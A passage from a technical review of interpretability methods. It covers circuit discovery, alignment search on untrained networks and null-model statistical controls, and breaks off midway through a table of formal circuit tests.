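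The last problem is the most serious, because the two rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts and 89% of the others, so it must mostly use the first person's gender. The replication ran the pruning with 100 different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to count. Many of those circuits were wrong on almost every same-gender prompt. They had the same training data as the better circuits and similar scores, and which rule the search found depended on the random seed.

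Still, pruning can lead to a correct account. Gao and colleagues studied what determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two, and simplified the circuit by hand. They concluded that one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head responds if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This account predicts two unusual mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes only one bracket, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average until the model closes two in a flat list. The full, unpruned model made both mistakes. These successful predictions are much stronger evidence for the account than a low loss in the pruned model, because the search had not optimized the circuit to predict these errors.

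### Normalization and cancelling effects

Small circuits do so well partly because the final normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the whole stream has a length of 50. The signal is then 5 out of 50, or 0.10 after normalization. If we keep only five of those components and ablate nearly everything else, so that the stream has a length of 2, the signal falls to 0.5. After normalization it is 0.25, so the circuit favours the correct answer two and a half times as strongly as the full network does.

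This is the effect that Rushing and Nanda measured after removing single heads, but it is much larger when a search removes most of the network. To prevent it, the replication froze the normalization, using the full model's scale in the pruned model. In the example, the signal would then be 0.5 divided by 50, or 0.01. As expected, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. With freezing, more circuits handled same-gender prompts correctly in the larger of two models, but fewer did in the smaller one. These results may partly reflect luck, because the replication tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 seeds. Freezing removes one way for a circuit to score well without copying the model, but the search can find others.

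Interpretability researchers who discussed the replication pointed out that a search that can ablate many parts at once can choose parts whose effects cancel in the way needed to produce the correct answer. For example, suppose part P adds 1 to the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, and part S subtracts 2. The full model's lead is −1, so it gets the answer wrong. Ablating S leaves a lead of +1, so the search reports P as a circuit for the correct answer.

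They suggest repeatedly ablating different random selections of the parts outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, and requiring the circuit to work every time. In the example, P fails whenever S is not ablated. A stricter version uses an adversary to search for the most damaging selection. The adversary needs limits, because if it could choose a new selection for each prompt, it could exploit random noise to break a genuine circuit. One solution is to make it choose a single selection for a whole batch of prompts.

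### Two pathways, three faithful circuits

Random ablation does not help when two circuits run in parallel and either one is enough to produce the behaviour, a case that Wang and colleagues raised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest example, in which an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B.

There are four possible circuits: A, B, both or neither. If everything outside the circuit is zero-ablated, all but the last reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, and because the two components are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break it. Randomly ablating the outside component doesn't rule out any of these three circuits either, because each component gives the right output whether or not the other is present.

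Setting one component to a chosen value does separate them:

| Circuit | Normal output | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every column. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Without such interventions, researchers can conclude only that either component is sufficient and that the data do not favour one description over another.

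Conmy and colleagues tried their three methods on a similar gate in a tiny transformer. Two heads output x = 1 and y = 1, and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 1 if either input is 1. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the second was enough, and then had to keep the second. Ranking found neither head. The ReLU's input is −1, where the function is flat, so the gradient and both heads' importance scores are zero. Mask learning found one head and added several unnecessary nodes.

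A low importance score, like a harmless ablation, can therefore mean redundancy instead of irrelevance.

### Counting every circuit

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a small enough network. Méloux and colleagues did this with a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could be computing, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

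The test is easy to pass because there are up to 262,144 ways to choose among the network's 18 connections, and a circuit only has to give the right output for XOR's four input combinations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations (combinations of circuit and interpretation) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

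Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers. Any circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of those 3,209, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least that many.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations that passed the same tests, which shows that the ambiguity does not depend on training. Unlike a reset network, these networks had the behaviour, so the result is not evidence that the search produces explanations for behaviour that is absent.

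### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers in 2026 found similar ambiguity in language models but disagreed about what it means. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then trained another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The first had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, and they shared only 96. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

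Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the task, and the more they found, the less all of them had in common. They also found a circuit with only three connections, none of which was essential, because the search could find another good circuit after any of them was removed. They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in the model's normal operation and are not just backups that switch on after damage.

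The reported figures give a reason to doubt that the second circuit is an independent pathway like B in the OR example. Removing the first circuit's connections and keeping all the others reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, so an independent pathway should have kept the answers right. The 96 shared connections may have been essential, or setting so many connections to zero may have done harm of its own. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal damages the model. Even so, the second circuit may work by itself partly because the mask removes everything that would interfere with it.

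The amount of selection is also large. Specifying which 1,158 of about 32,500 connections to keep takes roughly 7,200 bits, ten times as many as specifying the 68 connections that ACDC kept for comparing years. Specifying the three-connection circuit takes only about 42 bits. That is too little selection to fit hundreds of two-way questions by luck, so a circuit that small has to rely on what the trained components already do.

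In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion with ACDC. The models had to copy the next token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which might suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

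But the circuits worked across token frequencies. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also found different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore describe the search as sampling from a set of equally valid circuits, and recommend repeating it and keeping the connections that most runs select.

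Small transformers trained on a task with two rules provided a check that the tests could detect a real difference. One rule copied from the prompt, and the other used a memorized answer. Direct ablations had already shown that the rules used different components, and the circuit analysis found the difference too.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues penalized overlap between circuits and found circuits with little in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core without using such a penalty. Penalizing overlap shows how different two working circuits can be, but not how often an ordinary search would find such different ones, or whether the intact model uses both.

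Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the scoring method can hide these differences. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Keeping them all raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The resulting score mostly measures a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

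The opposite problem also occurs, when one circuit contains several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits for addition and for remembering which object is in which box, then ran one search on an equal mixture of the two tasks. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

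| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% also appear in at least one of the separate circuits, and most appear in only one, even though the mixed circuit looks like a single mechanism for both tasks. Circuits for variants of a single task can differ too. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as prompts with different sentence structures or different numbers of people. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in seven neither did. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a set of prompts even if the model handles those prompts in several different ways.

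### When a harder search is still evidence

Some researchers think circuit searches are still reasonably sound despite these results. They argue that a search with enough freedom will find something in any network, so how well the circuit fits and how many nodes it needs matter more than whether one is found. All three of Conmy and colleagues' methods fitted the trained network better than the reset one, and the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one.

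If the model has 10,000 nodes, choosing 10 of them takes about 110 bits and choosing 30 takes about 290. The search would then have needed about 180 more bits to specify the nonsense circuit than the real one, which suggests that the model already contained more of the structure needed for the real task.

Finding a circuit is weaker evidence that a model has the relevant structure if the search often succeeds in null models, which lack that structure. Suppose a search finds a small, faithful circuit in 90% of models with the structure and 5% of models without it. A success then multiplies the odds that the structure was already there by 18. If the search succeeded in 60% of null models instead, a success would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Formal tests of circuits make this kind of comparison explicit.

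The nonsense task is a fair null only if it is otherwise as difficult as the real task, and it may not be. After a phrase like "when Rita went home," the model gives a high probability to a pronoun, and the nonsense circuit has to suppress that prediction before "when" can outrank it. Some of the circuit's 20 extra nodes may do this. A task that requires "he" after female names and "she" after male ones would be a closer match, because the possible answers would be the same as in the real task.

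Even a fair comparison can show only that the search found something in the model that was useful for the task, not that the model uses the resulting circuit. The pruning runs that learned the wrong rule for same-gender prompts used real information about gender in a trained model, and they reached the same low loss as the runs that learned the right rule.

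## Interchange interventions and alignment maps on random networks

Researchers can start from an algorithm that would produce a behaviour, rather than search for a circuit, and test whether the network computes the algorithm's intermediate steps. They replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They first have to find the value among the activations, and a flexible enough search can succeed even in a random network. The test still looks harder to pass by accident than an ablation test, because every swap has to produce one particular answer.

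### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and its two hidden neurons rotate them by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The hypothesized algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ and V₂, and outputs V₁ AND V₂.

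An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, giving V₁ its source value changes the algorithm's output from false to true. To test whether h₁ plays the role of V₁, we run the network on the base but set h₁ to its source value, 0.60. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and h₁ fails the test.

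The alignment map here is a rotation of the hidden layer back by 20°, which gives two new coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation produces the hidden state for (1, 1), and the answer changes to "true". The network's answer also matches the algorithm's after every other swap, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (the share of swaps after which the two answers match) is 100%.

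In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original version, the researcher chooses how many rotated coordinates each variable gets, but a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too. The researcher also has to supply the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

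The standard test case is hierarchical equality. Given four objects w, x, y and z, the network must decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network to do this perfectly and tested three algorithms that solve the task. The table gives the best accuracy they found for each. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
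| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

These scores come from the swaps used to learn the rotation, but they differ clearly between algorithms and between layers. They suggest that the first layer has already compared the objects in each pair. Searching over groups of neurons without a rotation reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm.

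Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a layer has computed the variable aligned with it. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. Using DAS, they found a variable for whether one word implies the other (as "taxi" implies "car"), with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split this variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The layer may therefore have represented only the words, with later layers computing the relation between them.

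### Why a flexible enough map always succeeds

The definition of an alignment does not require the map to be a rotation. In principle, any map will do if it can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further restrictions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
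2. The activations in every layer determine the input, as they almost surely do in a random transformer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in a suitable order of layers, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose there are four possible inputs, one variable in the algorithm, and two neurons in the hidden layer.

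1. Let the map turn the hidden state for input n into the pair (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. It identifies the input, so it also determines the variable's value.
2. Swap the first coordinate, with input 2 as the base and input 4 as the source. The result is (4, 2), a pair that no input produces, so the map is still free to match it with any unused hidden state.
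3. The pair (4, 2) reveals both the source and the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. Choose an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer, and match it with (4, 2).
4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

Every swap now gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The argument extends to infinitely many inputs because there are always enough unused hidden states. But the map is a table of 12 answers worked out in advance with the algorithm, so the network only has to be able to produce the outputs.

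The fifth assumption excludes random networks from the theorem. It is needed for runs without a swap, in which the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its own answer. Steps 2 to 4 don't use it, so if a random network can produce both answers from its hidden layer, the same construction gets all 12 swaps between different inputs right.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Gradient descent may not find it, and a lookup table does not generalize to inputs that are not in it.

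### Near-perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well such maps can be learned. They compared a map that only selects neurons, a rotation, and a nonlinear map. The nonlinear map was a RevNet, a small neural network whose every step can be reversed. For the hierarchical equality task, they used networks with 16 neurons per layer, learned each map from 1.28 million swaps, and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

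On the trained network, rotations again did much worse in the third layer. The nonlinear map was close to perfect in all three layers for both algorithms that compare objects, so its scores no longer showed where the comparison happened. On an untrained network, the most complex nonlinear map still scored over 80%. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the method each network used. The task was a logical formula that can be computed as (a AND b) OR (b AND c) or as b AND (a OR c), and they trained one network to use each method. In the second layer, where each network had been trained to hold its method's intermediate values, rotations gave nearly perfect scores for the method the network had learned, but only about 0.75 and 0.65 for the method it had not. With the nonlinear map, these differences nearly disappeared,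 so the map could align a network with the method it had not learned about as well as with the one it had.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. The algorithm's variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm outputs the other person. They swapped half of the mapped coordinates in the middle layer and scored the choice between the two names, so guessing would be right about half the time.

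With a nonlinear map, random models of every size could be aligned with the algorithm with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training, but their trained versions could still be aligned, though less accurately than their random versions. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

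The learned maps had limits that the theorem's map does not. In the trained equality network, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the identity of w stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, it memorized them, getting over 99% right, but when they used 1.28 million, it could not exceed 55% even on the training swaps.

The results also depended heavily on the test data. In the main name-task experiment, the test sentences were new but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names. This fits results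 from sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, which give each token a consistent vector but do not group tokens by meaning.

New inputs do not always expose the problem, though. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so practically every test input was new, yet untrained networks scored over 80%. A likely reason is that a RevNet can learn to compare two vectors by itself, and that comparison works for any vectors.

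### Rotations do much worse, except in very wide networks

In their original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues froze a randomly initialized network that performed at chance on hierarchical equality and trained only the rotation. DAS could not raise the accuracy at all in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports a highest score of 0.64, for a hidden layer 256 times as wide as the input.

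Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The evidence supports this for narrow networks, but accuracy rises with width, which suggests that a rotation can construct a little new behaviour. Kernel theory offers an explanation. Whether two vectors are equal depends on the squares of their differences, and a linear map can read such products from the output of a wide random ReLU layer.

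Geiger and colleagues did not run this check on the BERT model, but the blog post does. The best score was 0.95 for the trained model and between 0.36 and 0.39 for a random one. Scores so far below 0.50 are odd for a choice between two answers, but they may come from the averaged F1 score that the post uses for task performance, which gives 0.33 to a model that always returns the same answer. In the trained model, DAS also failed to fit randomly shuffled answers, scoring 0.51. This is one person's small experiment, but it agrees with the other evidence that rotations have little ability to create an alignment where none exists.

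### Dormant pathways

Rotations can still give a false result in a trained network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in a network with three hidden neurons. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary with the input. The third carries the input's effect to the output.

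For example, let h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead adds 2 to each, because the base and source differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal passes the test, although the network never uses h₁ or h₂ to carry x to the output.

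Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP on the name task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping the component along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire output increased it by 8%. Part of a swap can have a larger effect than the whole, as in the toy network, where swapping h₁ and h₂ completely leaves h₂ at 0 and has no effect. Such a result is a warning sign but not proof that a direction is spurious, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the full swap. Checking for unusually large changes to the activations would not settle the matter either, because swapping along a direction never moves the state further than the full swap does.

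Makelov and colleagues suggest checking more directly by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and swapping along what remains. In the toy network, this leaves h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears, showing that the original effect was an illusion.

A group including Geiger, a co-author of the original paper, wrote a reply. Its main argument, as summarized in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is that a direction that faithfully represents a variable may well have a part that later layers ignore. Suppose an earlier layer writes x into both h₁ and h₂, and later layers read only h₂. The diagonal then correctly describes where the network puts x, even though its h₁ part has no effect. The reply is right that an ignored part does not make a direction illusory. But in this case h₂ varies with the input, so swapping h₂ alone would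 still work, and the check that Makelov and colleagues proposed would give the correct result.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can occur without a dormant pathway. A linear map can pass the test by joining two directions that the network uses for different things. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when pushed. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always make the first direction appear to control the second if the property splits the inputs into two groups that are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group.

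To demonstrate this, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B has no reason to follow this rule, yet they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted its predictions between singular and plural verbs. The map was a rotation followed by a general linear transformation of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

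The extra flexibility helps because it removes a limit on how far a swap can move the state. Suppose two inputs differ by a distance D along one direction, and the output depends on a second, perpendicular direction. A swap that uses only a rotation can move the state along the second direction by at most D/2, however many coordinates it exchanges. The diagonal in the toy network reaches this limit, turning a difference of 4 into a shift of 2. A general linear map has no such limit because it can stretch the difference by any factor.

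Their second case is a hypothesis that a researcher might believe. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes that a model might do this with a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a carry. If that variable's value is replaced with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should become 81. Searching with rotations did not reveal such a variable, but searching with the slightly more flexible map did, and its swaps were accurate on new problems.

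Ablation then gave reason to doubt the result. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two directions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when they removed two random directions. The ones digits produce a carry in 45% of additions of two-digit numbers, so if the two directions held the only record of the carry, removing them should have caused far more errors. The score was about 2.5 standard deviations below the average for random directions, so the directions may play a small role. Other parts of the model might also have compensated for their removal. But the same method could make a carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

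Plotting the two coordinates gave further evidence. For the carry and the invented grammar rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, which the model does perform, the two directions could be aligned.

### Restricting the map

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps and defend that choice empirically. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do represent causal variables this way, so the restriction could hide real structure. The restriction also would not have excluded the false carry variable, because the map used to find it was linear.

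Limiting how much an alignment map can stretch vectors would be stricter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using only linear maps between the activations and the simpler description that cannot lengthen a vector in either direction. Although this definition was not designed to answer the theorem, applying such a limit to alignment maps would prevent a small difference between inputs from having a large effect on the output.

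Restricted maps can fail even when a model performs the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for a carry variable in two versions of a model. It tested them on four-digit additions chosen so that a swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These failures show that the method cannot align every model with every algorithm. The models may still use a carry, but represent it nonlinearly or somewhere the search did not cover.

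## Controls that separate learned structure from structure present without training

A score from a probe, a circuit search or an alignment map means little without a comparison score from the same analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism. Researchers can build such a network in several ways, which support different conclusions.

### What each null model can answer

| Null model | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
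| --- | --- | --- |
| Full re-initialization | Does the score require any training at all? | Weights and activations may differ greatly in size from the trained ones |
| Fresh weights with matched mean and variance | Does it require more than weights of the right size? | Loses very large individual weights |
| Trained embeddings with random blocks | Did the attention layers and MLPs add anything to the embeddings? | Cannot show what the embeddings learned |
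| Permuted weights | Does it require the trained arrangement of the weights? | Any parts left unshuffled can still do some of the task |
| One block re-initialized | Does it depend on what this block learned? | Later layers never adapted to the random block |
| Early checkpoint | Did the structure appear after this point in training? | There is usually only one such network |
| Shuffled labels or a nonsense task | How much can the analysis fit by itself? | The false task may be harder or easier than the real one |

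A fully re-initialized network is the easiest random baseline to beat. If the trained network scores no better, its score is not evidence of learning. A better score could come from the embeddings, the layers or just the size of the weights. The other random networks help narrow down the source by keeping more of the trained network. For example, the test of geographical knowledge in Pythia kept the trained embeddings.

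Replacing trained weights with independent random values of the same mean and variance shows what weights of that size do without any learned pattern. A trained matrix often amplifies a few directions much more than the rest, and this replacement reduces that imbalance. Permuting the trained weights keeps every individual value, including the rare large ones, but reduces the imbalance in much the same way.

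Re-initializing a single block is a suitable control for a claim about that block. The researcher should apply the probe or sparse autoencoder directly to the block's output, because a lower score further along the network may only mean that the later layers cannot handle the random block's output.

A checkpoint from just before the behaviour appeared is often the closest available match to the finished model, because it has the same training data and similar weights. If the analysis scores equally well on both, the score does not track the behaviour. The most complex alignment maps failed this test on the name task, because they fitted Pythia even before its first training step.

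Shuffled labels and nonsense tasks keep the trained network unchanged but change what the analysis has to find. Shuffled labels give each prompt an arbitrary answer, so an analysis can succeed only by memorizing and should fail on new prompts. A nonsense task, like the one that replaced pronouns with "is" and "when", has a consistent rule, so an analysis can also succeed on new prompts. This makes nonsense tasks a better check on circuit searches than shuffled labels.

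*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations at the layer under study. This takes little compute but does not suit every method. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights scores the same after refitting. The rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons' activations.

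### Why an untrained checkpoint can have the wrong scale

Weight-matched random networks resembled trained models more than untrained checkpoints did. Heap and colleagues suggested that this was because weights grow during training. A simplified calculation shows how large the effect of that growth can be.

Suppose a transformer has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and normalizes the input to each. If the embedding starts with a squared length of 1 and each of the 24 layers adds an independent vector with a squared length of 0.1, the final residual stream has a squared length of 3.4. The embedding supplies 29% of it.

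Tripling every weight leaves the pattern of weights unchanged but makes the embedding three times as long, for a squared length of 9. Each layer normalizes its input and then applies two matrices in turn, so its output becomes nine times as long, with a squared length of 8.1. The total squared length is then 203.4, of which the embedding supplies only 4%. Attention scores also become nine times as large, because they depend on the product of the query and key weights, so attention that was almost uniform can become sharp.

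The enlarged network has still learned nothing, but ablation affects it differently. If later layers' outputs stay fixed, the final streams before and after removing the embedding have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the original network and 0.98 in the enlarged one. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its untrained checkpoint might mistake this effect of larger weights for the model having learned to rely less on its embeddings.

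Training enlarges some weights more than others, so scaling each matrix separately to match the trained network works better than multiplying everything by one number. Before running the analysis, it also helps to compare the null with the trained network on the length of the activations at each layer and how sharply attention is concentrated in each head.

### The Monte Carlo test

Random networks differ from one another, so a single null model is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends drawing B null models, running the complete analysis on each, and calculating

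p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were just another draw from the null family, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the trained network would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator of p counts the trained network itself and keeps p from reaching zero.

The test is valid for any number of null models, B, but its p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). This minimum is 0.091 for B = 10, so no result could pass the usual 5% threshold. It falls to 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for multiple comparisons needs at least 239 null models for any one layer to pass.

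An untrained checkpoint gives only one draw, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. More draws require new random weights or, for early checkpoints, new training runs with different seeds. It is easier to get more draws with permutations and nonsense tasks, because a researcher can shuffle the weights again or choose another pair of words.

### A worked example for a circuit

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model has a circuit for choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject of a sentence. Faithfulness is the share of new prompts on which the circuit chooses the same verb as the full trained model, so guessing gives about 50%.

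1. Before starting, the researcher fixes the procedure: 400 prompts for the search, 1,000 prompts with different nouns for scoring, resampled replacement values and a circuit of exactly 60 connections. The search will run five times with different seeds, and the researcher will keep the circuit that does best on the search prompts.
2. On the trained model, this procedure finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 93%.
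3. The researcher shuffles the model's weights 20 times to make 20 reset networks. The whole procedure runs again on each one, with five seeds and 60 connections. The target is still the trained model's answers.
4. The 20 null scores, in order, are 54, 54, 55, 55, 56, 57, 57, 58, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 62, 63, 64, 66, 68 and 71.

The trained model's circuit scores 93%, and none of the 20 null scores from reset networks is that high, so p = (1 + 0)/21 = 0.048. The null scores average 60%, so the increment over the null is 33 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, so the reset networks achieve, on average, 10 of the 43 points by which the trained circuit beats guessing.

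The researcher should report both figures because p does not measure the size of the difference. A circuit with 73% faithfulness would also have p = 0.048, but its increment would be only 13 points.

The reset networks show that the circuit depends on the trained arrangement of the weights. The researcher needs a different null to test whether the search created the link to the two verbs. Suppose the researcher runs the same search on the trained model with 20 random pairs of target words, where each pair has one word for singular subjects and one for plural. The score covers only the choice between the two words, so the circuit does not have to suppress "is" and "are". If these circuits average 88% and two of them reach 93% or more, then p = (1 + 2)/21 = 0.14 and the increment is 5 points.

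Together, the two results would suggest that the model distinguishes singular from plural subjects, but that the search can attach this distinction to almost any pair of words. The 93% would then be weak evidence that the model itself uses this circuit to choose its verbs.

The search effort has to be the same for the trained network and the nulls because more attempts produce better scores. If repeated searches on one network vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 8 points above the average run. Comparing the best of ten for the trained network with single runs for the nulls would therefore add about 8 points to the increment. Likewise, if the researcher tunes the search settings for the trained network, each null should get the same number of adjustments.

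### Why it is not enough to test the finished circuit

A check that needs less computation would keep the 60 connections from the trained model in each reset network and measure their faithfulness there. In the invented study, these scores would probably all be close to 50%, and the increment would rise from 33 points to about 43.

This test is too easy to pass because the search chose those 60 connections to suit one particular set of weights, and there is no reason to expect them to work with another. Even a mask that created the behaviour itself would pass. For example, if a supermask that classifies handwritten digits in one random network were applied to a second, accuracy would presumably fall to chance, although neither network has learned anything. The test shows only that the choice of connections depends on the weights. Rerunning the search on each null network gives it the same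 opportunity to produce a good circuit.

Researchers also have to refit probes, alignment maps and sparse autoencoders on every null model, because a probe trained on one network's activations will usually fail on another's, even if both contain the same information.

### Testing six known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to circuits that other researchers had already described. Three of the tests are strict:

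- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one. To obtain useless connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, then measured how much its score changed when they removed one of the new connections.

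The study covered six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of x's. The induction circuit was in a two-layer transformer, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code, was in a four-layer one. The other two were in GPT-2 small, where one completes names and the other compares years.

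| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
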